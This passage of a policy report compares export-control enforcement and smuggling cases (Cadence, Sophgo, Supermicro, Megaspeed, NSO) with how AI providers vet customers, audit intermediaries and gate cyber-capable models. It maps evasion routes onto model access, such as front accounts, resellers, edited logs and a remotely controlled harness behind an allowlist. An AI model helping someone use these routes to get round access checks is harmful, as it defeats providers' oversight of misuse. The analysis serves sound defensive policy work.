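### China and the 60-day rule

For more than two years before October 2022, the Chinese government didn't allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to conduct any end-use checks, a Bureau official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). American officials could put companies on the Unverified List, but the companies could do little about it if their own government was blocking the checks.

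In October 2022 the Bureau introduced two deadlines, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. If the Bureau couldn't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it would start to place the company on the Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevented the check for another 60 days, the Bureau would start to move the company to the Entity List. The Entity List is much harsher because sellers generally need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by the American rules, and the Bureau often refuses to grant one.

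Chinese companies began contacting American officials to arrange checks, according to Pan in the South China Morning Post. The Bureau completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after the change. It also evidently followed through on its threat, moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

The timing strongly suggests that the rule caused most of this, though the number of checks doesn't measure how thorough they were. The policy could also punish a company for its government's decision. It worked because the companies wanted American goods, had more to lose from refused visits than their government did, and could lobby that government. A company that can buy the same item elsewhere, or that exists only to make one purchase, would feel much less pressure.

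### How to read an unfavourable rate

The Bureau told its auditors that almost 20 per cent of the Russia and Belarus checks had a result that was not favourable, and that this showed the checks were effective. The figure suggests that specialists are finding suspicious companies, but it doesn't measure what share of exports are diverted or how much diversion the checks miss.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 100,000 shipments are diverted to forbidden users. Specialists choose 1,000 suspicious-looking shipments to check, and officers find that 200 of them were diverted. The diversion rate is 20 per cent among the checked shipments but 1 per cent overall, and the checks have missed 800 of the 1,000 diverted shipments. The Bureau could report the same 20 per cent if 5,000 shipments had been diverted and it had missed 4,800.

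The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Better intelligence would raise it, because specialists would waste fewer visits on honest buyers. Hiring more officers might lower it, since they would also check less suspicious buyers. The fall in Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate in 2025, when State also began more checks, is therefore weak evidence that buyers behaved better.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General put the coverage of end-use checks at less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year. The Bureau objected that most American exports are outside its authority, and that many, such as farm products, don't call for a security check. That objection is fair, since coverage of the shipments that matter could be much higher. But the Bureau also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would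 encourage rushed visits. Without that estimate, it's hard to say whether 1,840 checks is nearly enough or far too few.

Suppose, for illustration, that each shipment has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, independently of the others. A buyer who receives 20 shipments then has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of facing at least one check. It would take 69 shipments to raise that chance to one half. If an officer who visits recognises diversion only half the time, the chance of catching the buyer over 20 shipments drops to about 10 per cent.

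Targeting improves these odds. If a suspicious buyer has a 5 per cent chance of a check on each shipment, the chance of at least one check in 20 shipments rises to 64 per cent. But a smuggler can split the orders among ten companies that appear unconnected. Each company then looks less suspicious, and if one fails a check, the other nine can keep buying.

A favourable result shows only where an item was on the day of the visit and what the company said about it. A large machine tool is hard to move, so that may be good evidence for some time, but microchips fit in a suitcase, and the distributor in Turkey could sell them the following week. Some buyers will still behave better because they expect a visit, and counts of bad ratings don't include the diversion this prevents. The effect could be large or negligible, and according to the auditors, the Bureau has no real ability to measure how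 much its checks improve compliance.

### What happens after a bad result

The audit of the Russia and Belarus checks found problems with how cases were selected. Eight specialists chose them, mostly with manual searches and spreadsheets. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most didn't say whether they used the Bureau's main guidance on selecting high-risk transactions, and one was unfamiliar with it. This makes the unfavourable rate even harder to interpret, because it depends partly on which specialist chose the cases.

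The checks were also poorly documented. The auditors examined 157 of them, including every unfavourable result and 25 favourable ones, and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the Bureau's main system. Specialists later produced documents for most of these, but for seven checks they found nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors had often made the final decision without seeing the photographs or shipping papers.

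Follow-up was slow and incomplete. Of the 38 unfavourable checks, seven had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to an entry on the internal watch list, and another 19 did only after the auditors asked. The longest delay was 706 days. One company said to be in Hong Kong had no premises there and didn't answer the request for a check. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. The Bureau attributed the lapses to staff turnover and to its workload after the sanctions on Russia.

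These failures matter because a visit doesn't by itself stop later sales. If the company isn't on the watch list, the next licensing officer may approve a sale to a buyer that a colleague couldn't find. Punishment takes longer still, generally four or five years per case, so the Bureau had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened in those two years on exports to Russia or Belarus.

### Auditing a company that passes on model access

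The equivalent for a model provider would be to audit an integrator or intermediary. In the earlier example, an integrator sells a security product to a consultancy. The provider's staff might pick several safety identifiers linked to heavy network scanning and ask the integrator who those users are. The integrator would produce its contract with the consultancy, and the consultancy would produce its client's permission for the test. The provider's staff would then contact the client, using details they had found independently, to ask whether it had agreed.

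That last call achieves most of what a site visit would, because it's the first step that doesn't rely on documents from the party being audited. Visiting the integrator's office would add less than visiting a factory does, since there's no machine to find. An auditor might still want to watch staff retrieve records from the live system instead of accepting a prepared file.

A provider would also have one advantage over an export control officer, because it can compare the total traffic it billed to the integrator's account with the integrator's own records for each user. A large gap would suggest missing logs or undeclared users. If the provider has kept the requests, it can also check whether their text fits the declared purpose. These comparisons are harder where a cloud company resells the model or the customer has zero data retention.

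The provider is the obvious party to demand an audit and could make one a condition of access. OpenAI could do this through its approval rule for intermediaries, and Anthropic through the extra conditions it attaches to its Covered Models. But the provider usually has no contract with the consultancy, so the integrator would need to obtain audit rights from its own customers and agree to use them. Confidentiality could be a serious obstacle, particularly in security work, where the client may not want anyone to know it commissioned a test.

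A government could also require audits by law. The closest American measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It places restrictions on supplying large amounts of computing power from advanced chips in overseas data centres to companies from Macau or from countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so a data centre may have to find out what a customer's work is for as well as who the customer is. The rule makes the company closest to the user vet its customers, but requiring an outside audit would be a further step.

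In 2024, the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that the Bureau require periodic outside reviews of chip makers' compliance programmes. Such reviews might suit intermediaries too, because one review of a large router's procedures would cover far more users than a visit to any single customer. An outside reviewer would also avoid a conflict of interest like the one GAO found among trade officials, since a provider earns money from the integrator it is auditing and its sales staff may be trying to expand the account.

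It's unclear whether any provider audits its customers in this way. Agreements with large integrators are mostly private, so they may contain audit rights that outsiders can't see. OpenAI has a related plan to keep its own cleared staff involved in its Defense Department work, but those employees would help run the system as well as monitor it.

If a provider started auditing, it could choose some customers at random in addition to the suspicious ones. The random sample would allow it to estimate how common misuse is, which the published results of targeted export checks do not. If auditors examined 300 randomly chosen customers of an integrator and found 15 breaking the rules, the rate among all its customers would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent, or higher if the auditors had missed some. The provider could repeat the audit a year later to see whether its rules were having any effect.

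If a customer refuses a check, a provider could follow the model of the Bureau's 60-day rule, first restricting the customer's access and later ending it. The provider could act much faster than the Bureau does, because it controls the service and doesn't need to warn thousands of exporters. An established integrator's product depends on the model, so it would probably cooperate, as the Chinese companies did, but the threat would do little to deter someone reselling stolen accounts.

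## What diversion cases and trade data show

Prosecutors can read a company's emails, contracts and shipping papers, so court cases often reveal details that an end-use check can't, such as how the goods left and what the seller knew. In some recent cases the buyers deceived the seller, while in others the seller's own staff helped the buyers.

### Cadence's customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, because the university was using American components in supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told staff by email the same day that sales to the university now needed a licence.

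The sales continued without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary made at least 59 exports to the university under the name Central South CAD Center by September 2020. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counts 56, worth more than $45 million. Cadence's staff installed hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals.

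Cadence's sales team knew who the customer was. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters and to use the alias in English. In 2019 an employee had a weekly email recalled and reissued without the mention of the Chinese army. Sales staff earned commissions, and some hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff. When Cadence ended the relationship, it let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company that some employees regarded as effectively the same organisation. Cadence supplied Phytium until February 2021, the same month that, according to its filings, it received the Commerce Department's first subpoena. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty.

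Cadence had the right rule and the right name on its list, but screening doesn't work if sales staff supply a different name. The downloads are the part of the case most like model access. They passed through Cadence's own systems for years, so the company had repeated chances to notice who was collecting the software.

### Huawei's design, Sophgo's order

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, appears to have been deceived into making chips for Huawei. It had stopped supplying the Chinese technology company in September 2020 because of American restrictions. According to TechSpot, which cites Reuters' unnamed sources, Huawei then gave its chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC. TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the chips, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*.

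The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to support this, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

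That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so one that large would imply sales of at least $500 million. Taiwan News reported that the department had taken no formal action at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that six months later TechInsights also found TSMC-made chips in Huawei's next processor. TSMC may have made them before it cut Sophgo off.

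TSMC had the whole design, because a manufacturer can't make a chip without it. The design closely resembled an earlier Huawei processor that TSMC had produced, so TSMC might have caught the order by comparing it with its past work for Huawei. A model provider that reads its customers' prompts is in a similar position, since it can see the work without knowing whom the work is for. It could compare new traffic with the past work of customers it has banned, although prompts are much easier to reword than chips are to redesign.

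### AI servers through South-East Asia

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and a colleague directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order the servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Most of them allegedly went on to China, including about $510 million worth in three weeks in spring 2025.

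Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly sent Supermicro's compliance team forged documents to show that the South-East Asian company was the real buyer, and filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers for government auditors to inspect. The charges are unproven. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, which commissioned its own inquiry.

If the prosecutors' allegations are true, the forged paperwork was convincing, but the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's premises could have asked why it wanted them.

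In testimony to Congress in 2025, Allen, a technology policy researcher, cited a report in The Information that other smugglers, after learning of a coming inspection, had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. This is possible because officials usually have to give advance notice of a visit.

The suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, are harder to assess. They began largely with a gap between customs data and Nvidia's own count. Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth over $4.6 billion, between 2023 and late 2025, according to customs data, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). Nvidia later said it had checked other warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many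 chips it had found there (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Nvidia also told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips that November, worth about $787 million. Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build them into servers, so a partner may have filled these orders without Nvidia's agreement. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia gave American officials a count of its partners' sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 chips too low. A supplier that sells through others may not know what its customers have, let alone how they use it.

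Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed may have rented computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, which could explain some of the suspicion without any smuggling. American rules generally allowed such rentals until the Bureau restricted them in November 2026.

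Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere other than their declared destination. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The ministry complained that Supermicro, whose records the police wanted, had cooperated only to a limited extent, and that American authorities had given little help despite repeated requests.

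A separate discovery in late November 2026 offers firmer evidence that licensed goods can end up in the wrong country. Chinese loan documents listed a rack of Nvidia chips in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. The rack's manufacturer, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers of servers reportedly found there to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped such racks under an export licence and, CNA reported, that it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. The licence didn't keep the goods in Malaysia, but investigators could use the serial numbers to identify whom to question.

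Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but its prosecutors have used fraud law instead. Since February 2025, they have charged four people and four companies with offences that include making false representations when buying servers. The police have also seized or restricted assets worth more than 56 million Singapore dollars, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Fraud law might also cover some people who lie to a model provider to get access, but police are less likely to pursue a false statement about a $200 account than one about a shipment of servers.

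### Ordinary parts in Russian weapons

Cheap electronic parts are harder to control than AI servers, because manufacturers make them in huge numbers and distributors sell them to almost anyone. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and other military systems together contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them designed by American companies.

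A case in New York shows how some of these parts may have travelled. Nikolay Goltsev and Kristina Puzyreva, a couple living in Canada, worked with a man in Brooklyn who ran two small electronics companies. They sent about 300 shipments, worth more than $7 million, to firms in places such as Turkey, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, which forwarded them to Russia. Goltsev used false names with the American suppliers. Because the buyer was a company in Brooklyn, each purchase could look like a domestic sale that needed no export licence.

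Ukrainian forces captured Russian equipment containing parts with the same make and part number as those in the shipments. That doesn't prove the parts came from these shipments, because a part number identifies a product, not an individual chip. Investigators also had the group's messages, and all three people pleaded guilty. Goltsev was jailed for 40 months and Puzyreva for two years.

### Spyware the seller could switch off

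NSO Group, an Israeli company, resembles a model provider more closely than a chip maker does. It sells government agencies Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner noticing. Customers depend on NSO after the sale because phone updates keep fixing the flaws that Pegasus exploits.

NSO's contracts limited Pegasus to investigating terrorism and other serious crime. In a 2021 transparency report, the company said it reviewed buyers' human rights records before selling to them and had turned down more than $300 million in business as a result. It had also cut off five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse. It had about 60 customers at the time.

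NSO maintained that its customers operated Pegasus themselves and that it couldn't see whom they were targeting. After a complaint, it could ask the customer for the system's logs, which the contract required the customer to provide. But outsiders uncovered most of the known abuse. Researchers at Amnesty International and at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that someone had used its servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices.

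NSO could act quickly once it knew of possible misuse. In August 2020 it learned that a customer might be using Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers during a London court case over the couple's children. According to the English High Court, NSO passed on a warning the same day and later ended the customer's contract. A Citizen Lab researcher had independently noticed the hacking at about the same time. By then the attackers had taken a large amount of data from the princess's phone.

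WhatsApp sued NSO in California. Documents in the case suggested that a customer had to do little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut this to around $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case is a rare example of a company enforcing its terms of use in court against a determined violator, but it took six years and required a defendant that WhatsApp could identify and locate.

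A model provider has two advantages over NSO. It normally receives the text of its customers' work, and it has so many customers that losing one rarely costs it much. Both advantages shrink when it sells through a large cloud company that keeps the text and accounts for a large share of its sales. The provider still has a contract and the power to cut access, but it may not know when to use that power until someone complains. Complaints may also be rarer than with Pegasus, which left traces on victims' phones. If an intruder uses an AI agent to search a company's network, the company may never learn which model the intruder used.

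### Estimating what nobody caught

Everyone in these cases was caught or at least publicly accused. Court records can't show how many others succeeded, so researchers have tried to estimate the total in other ways.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) how much AI computing power smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate was the equivalent of 530,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI started with the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which totalled about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all diversion, with a median of about 25 per cent.

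Epoch AI also made an estimate from sales within China. It multiplied the number of sellers there by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for sales outside this market. The central estimate was 700,000. Combining the two methods gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

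The range is more informative than the central figure. The assumed detection rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and no direct evidence from chip smuggling supports it. The same confirmed cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10 per cent detection rate as at 80 per cent. Two unproven cases, the Supermicro indictment and Megaspeed, make up about 90 per cent of the initial 282,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted nothing.

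Evidence from the resale market has similar weaknesses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Taken at face value, the sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100 chips, but CNAS considered this data unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same chips, and some may advertise chips they don't have.

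Customs records avoid some of these problems because officials in two countries record the same trade separately. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A server smuggled out of Malaysia might be missing from Malaysian records or listed under another destination, but Chinese customs officers had no reason to conceal it because importing it is legal in China.

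The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but could have other causes. Customs officers often record the country where a product was made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong and a Chinese import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. The comparison would miss any servers that entered China without a customs declaration.

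### Exports to Russia after 2022

Economists have used customs records more extensively to study trade with Russia. Western governments restricted thousands of products within months of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), a study for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, compared restricted products with unrestricted ones to look for evasion through Russia's neighbours.

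Researchers compared monthly exports of restricted and unrestricted products before and after the sanctions. Exports to countries such as Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan might have risen simply because many Russians moved there in 2022 with their money, but that should have increased demand for both groups of products. If exports of the restricted products rose much more, some were probably going on to Russia. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, which makes re-export easier.

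Exports of restricted products to these neighbours did rise more, but direct exports from Western countries to Russia fell by more than half, and the extra trade through the neighbours replaced only a small part of the loss. The study covers only the first months of sanctions, and it would miss goods that went through China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

Later figures show the same difference in scale. EU exports to Russia fell from about €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose about tenfold, from under €0.3 billion to about €2.7 billion. Even if all the extra goods went on to Russia, they replaced less than 5 per cent of the €51 billion lost. The tenfold rise is strong evidence of evasion, but it is a poor measure of how much took place because exports to Kyrgyzstan started so low.

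In May 2023 the Financial Times compared European export records for about $2 billion of controlled goods with the import records of Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Only about half of the goods appeared to have arrived. The rest may have been unloaded in Russia, which trucks from Europe often cross on their way to Central Asia.

The sanctions have worked less well for the products that matter most to Russia's army. The KSE Institute in Kyiv and an international working group on sanctions examined Russia's imports of a list of "battlefield goods", such as chips and navigation equipment. In the first ten months of 2023, imports of these goods from all countries were only about 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level. A determined buyer can keep getting the few items it needs most even when its total trade falls sharply.

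### Late and dear, or not at all

These figures support two readings. The first is that controls have failed, because the goods still arrive. In the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Chinese distributor said the trade in smuggled Nvidia chips was "like a seafood market" with no shortage. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. Russia was still building missiles with Western parts years after the first restrictions.

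The second reading is that controls work if the goods arrive late, cost more and come in smaller numbers. Epoch AI suggests smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Economists at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that the average price of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia had risen by 87 per cent since 2021, compared with 9 per cent for the same types of goods sold elsewhere. After an 87 per cent rise, a fixed budget buys 47 per cent less. Some of the increase may come from Russia buying better versions of the same products, which customs averages can't distinguish from price rises for identical items.

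Which of these readings applies depends on how much the buyer needs. Higher prices and delays limit an AI company that wants 100,000 chips, because it pays the higher price on each one, and a missile factory, because it needs new parts every month. They do much less to stop a buyer who needs only a few items.

Some of the harmful uses that worry model providers require continuing access, such as running a fraud operation or copying a model's abilities through millions of questions and answers. Raising the cost of access could reduce these uses. But an intruder who wants to break into one network may need only a few hours of access, and would hardly notice if it cost twice as much.

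Restrictions on model access may not even raise the price. The Chinese resellers that Huxiu described charge only 5 to 30 per cent of the official price. Someone who steals a server has to move and hide it and can sell it only once, whereas someone who steals model access pays none of the provider's running costs and can sell it to many people until the provider closes the account. The low price also reflects some poor or fake service, so buyers may not be getting the full model. But it suggests that providers haven't yet made unauthorised access scarce enough to be expensive, as export controls have done with smuggled chips.

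### What a violation costs the seller

Export law gives sellers strong reasons to look for diversion. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company intended or knew about the violation. In 2025 the maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations are crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

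The catch-all rules are an exception because most of them depend on what the seller knew. A company that ships a listed chip without the necessary licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake, but a company that unknowingly sells an ordinary pump to a weapons programme generally isn't. So even in export law, rules about purpose are harder to enforce against sellers than rules about products or customers.

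Companies can reduce their penalties by reporting their own violations. Under the Commerce Department's guidelines, a voluntary disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a civil penalty, while deliberately concealing a significant violation can increase the penalty. The Justice Department generally doesn't prosecute a company that discloses a violation promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Cadence, which didn't disclose its sales and cooperated only in part, got 20 per cent off the maximum criminal fine.

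After the two departments credited each other's fines, Cadence's penalties and forfeiture came to more than $140 million, about three times the $45 million in sales. Even if all of the sales revenue was profit, which is plausible for software that costs little to copy, the sales would have been unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught was above 32 per cent (45 ÷ 140). If the chance was only 10 per cent, the expected penalty would have been $14 million, well below the profit.

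The salespeople earned their commissions as the sales went through, while the company paid the penalty ten years after the first violation. Higher fines may therefore prevent fewer violations than changing how a company pays its staff or requiring that compliance officers have direct access to customers. A model provider whose account managers earn commissions on usage could have the same problem, because the accounts with the heaviest unexplained traffic may also be the most profitable.

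Usage policies put much less pressure on sellers. A provider that overlooks a breach of its own policy faces no penalty for that alone. It still has reasons to look for misuse, such as its reputation and the risk of lawsuits or new regulation. But it gets no equivalent of the fixed penalty reduction that exporters get for reporting a violation, and publishing its failures may only bring bad press.

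### Which routes work for model access

Most of the routes in these cases have a counterpart that needs no warehouse or shipping company.

| Route | Export example | Counterpart in model access | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer under another name | Cadence's university customer | Banned company using a subsidiary's or partner's account | Ownership records, network addresses |
| Front company ordering for someone else | Sophgo, allegedly for Huawei | Contractor running a banned client's work | Similarity to the client's earlier work |
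| Resale through a third country | Parts sent to Russia through Turkey | Router or unofficial reseller | More traffic than the buyer's own business needs |
| False declaration | Singapore server cases | False claim of permission to test a network | A call to the network's owner |
| Staged evidence | Replica servers | Edited logs or invented customer records | The provider's own traffic and billing records |

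Evading a model provider's restrictions generally takes less time and money than diverting hardware. Registering a front company and finding a freight agent takes days or weeks, while a user can open an account under a false name in minutes, as providers have often found. Losing the account also costs far less than having customs seize a container of servers.

Staged evidence is less useful against a model provider, which can check an intermediary's claims against its own billing records. The people accused in the Supermicro case could fill a warehouse with replicas because the auditors had no independent way to tell where the real servers were. If a reseller claims to serve 20 small law firms but sends enough requests for 20,000 programmers, the provider has a warning sign similar to the oversized orders Supermicro received from the South-East Asian company.

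The studies of Russia and Malaysia were possible because governments on both sides of a border publish data on the goods that cross it. No customs office records requests to an AI model, and providers and intermediaries keep their own figures private. An outside researcher would need the companies to share their data to find out whether a ban in one country had simply moved traffic to resellers in another.

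## What tests of customer vetting show

In several of these cases, buyers got past the sellers by using front companies and false names. Court records can't show how often sellers turn such buyers away, since a refused buyer rarely ends up in court. Investigators and researchers have tested this more directly by posing as customers.

### Undercover purchases

For GAO's *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), undercover investigators bought sensitive items from companies in the United States, including a gyro chip, which helps guide missiles and aircraft, and an accelerometer of a kind used in smart bombs. Buyers could often get such items with only a name and a credit card, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*.

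The sellers weren't breaking the law, because a company selling these items within the United States had no legal duty to check the buyer, according to Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009). GAO then sent non-working versions of the chip and the accelerometer to a country in South-East Asia. The Brooklyn companies in the Goltsev case exploited the same gap more than a decade later.

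GAO was looking for weaknesses, so its purchases show what a buyer could do but not how many sellers would have refused.

In a 2017 test, GAO found that vetting could also fail in a programme that had a duty to check. The US Defense Department, which gives surplus equipment to law enforcement agencies, approved an agency that GAO had invented, without speaking to anyone there first. GAO's investigators collected more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles.

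Regulators did better in 2016, when GAO applied for three licences to buy radioactive material. Regulators refused two and approved the third after an official accepted the applicant's assurances without examining the business closely. Three applications are too few to give a failure rate, but the results suggest that how well even an in-person check works depends on the questions the official asks.

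### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a much larger test on firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to find out who will own each company. Otherwise, the owner could use the company to open bank accounts and buy goods without being traced.

*Global Shell Games* reports an experiment in which researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the details of each enquiry to compare how firms treated ordinary and risky customers. Firms didn't ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of replies, and asked for no identity documents at all in 22 per cent.

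If each reply has a 22 per cent chance of requiring no documents, independently of the others, a customer who collects ten replies has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.78^10) of finding at least one firm that doesn't ask for any. Stricter checks at most firms would therefore do little to stop a customer who keeps trying other firms.

The firms also responded badly to some warning signs. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay a premium. Enquiries that suggested corruption got fewer replies, but also less compliance. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

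Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that those in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less than those in tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded to reminders about international law. One explanation is that foreign governments had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their checks, while most American states didn't require firms to identify a company's owners.

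These figures come from emails, and the researchers didn't form the companies. Some firms might have asked for documents before taking payment, and some that never replied may have been refusing. But a firm that asks for a passport may still accept a forged one. The first enquiries also date from 2011 and 2012, and many governments have changed their rules since.

The experiment matters to model providers partly because some of their customers are companies. A provider that checks a company's registration may confirm that the company is real even though nobody has identified its owner. A user can also try several sellers, since many routers and resellers offer access to the same models. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of AI providers, so the evidence on their vetting comes mostly from their own rules and users' complaints.

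### How OpenAI verifies organisations

OpenAI began asking some API customers for identification in April 2025. Singh (2025), in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reported that an organisation needed a government-issued ID from a supported country to use some advanced models. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that not every organisation would qualify.

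OpenAI now verifies businesses as well as the people who represent them. Its *API Organization Verification* explains that a customer may need business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product or model. For the business check, the customer should have its legal name, address and tax details ready.

The 90-day limit may be more useful than the document check. One ID can verify only about four organisations a year, so someone who needs dozens of verified accounts has to recruit people or obtain their documents. The limit does not stop a company that lies about its purpose and needs only one account.

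### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI vets customers more closely before giving them its strongest help with security work. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now also called Daybreak Access. OpenAI describes two tiers, with a further approval for its most restricted model.

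| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals from more of the general models, for authorised attacks on systems as well as defence |
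| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | A specialist model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk |

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves that the person signing in has it. OpenAI turns off password sign-in for these accounts, so someone who steals the password can't use it to get in. The owner could still lend someone the key or carry out a request for them.

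OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, planned use and risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approval is limited to the scope described earlier, and an approved company must still switch on Daybreak for the staff or API projects it chooses. The company can't choose a project that serves its own customers, and OpenAI forbids reselling the access, passing it on or building it into a product.

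For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to set up an allowlist of network addresses before they send requests. If someone uses a stolen API key from another network, the request should fail. But the allowlist can't identify the person giving instructions. If an approved company runs an open harness on its own server, an intruder controlling it remotely would still be sending requests from a permitted address.

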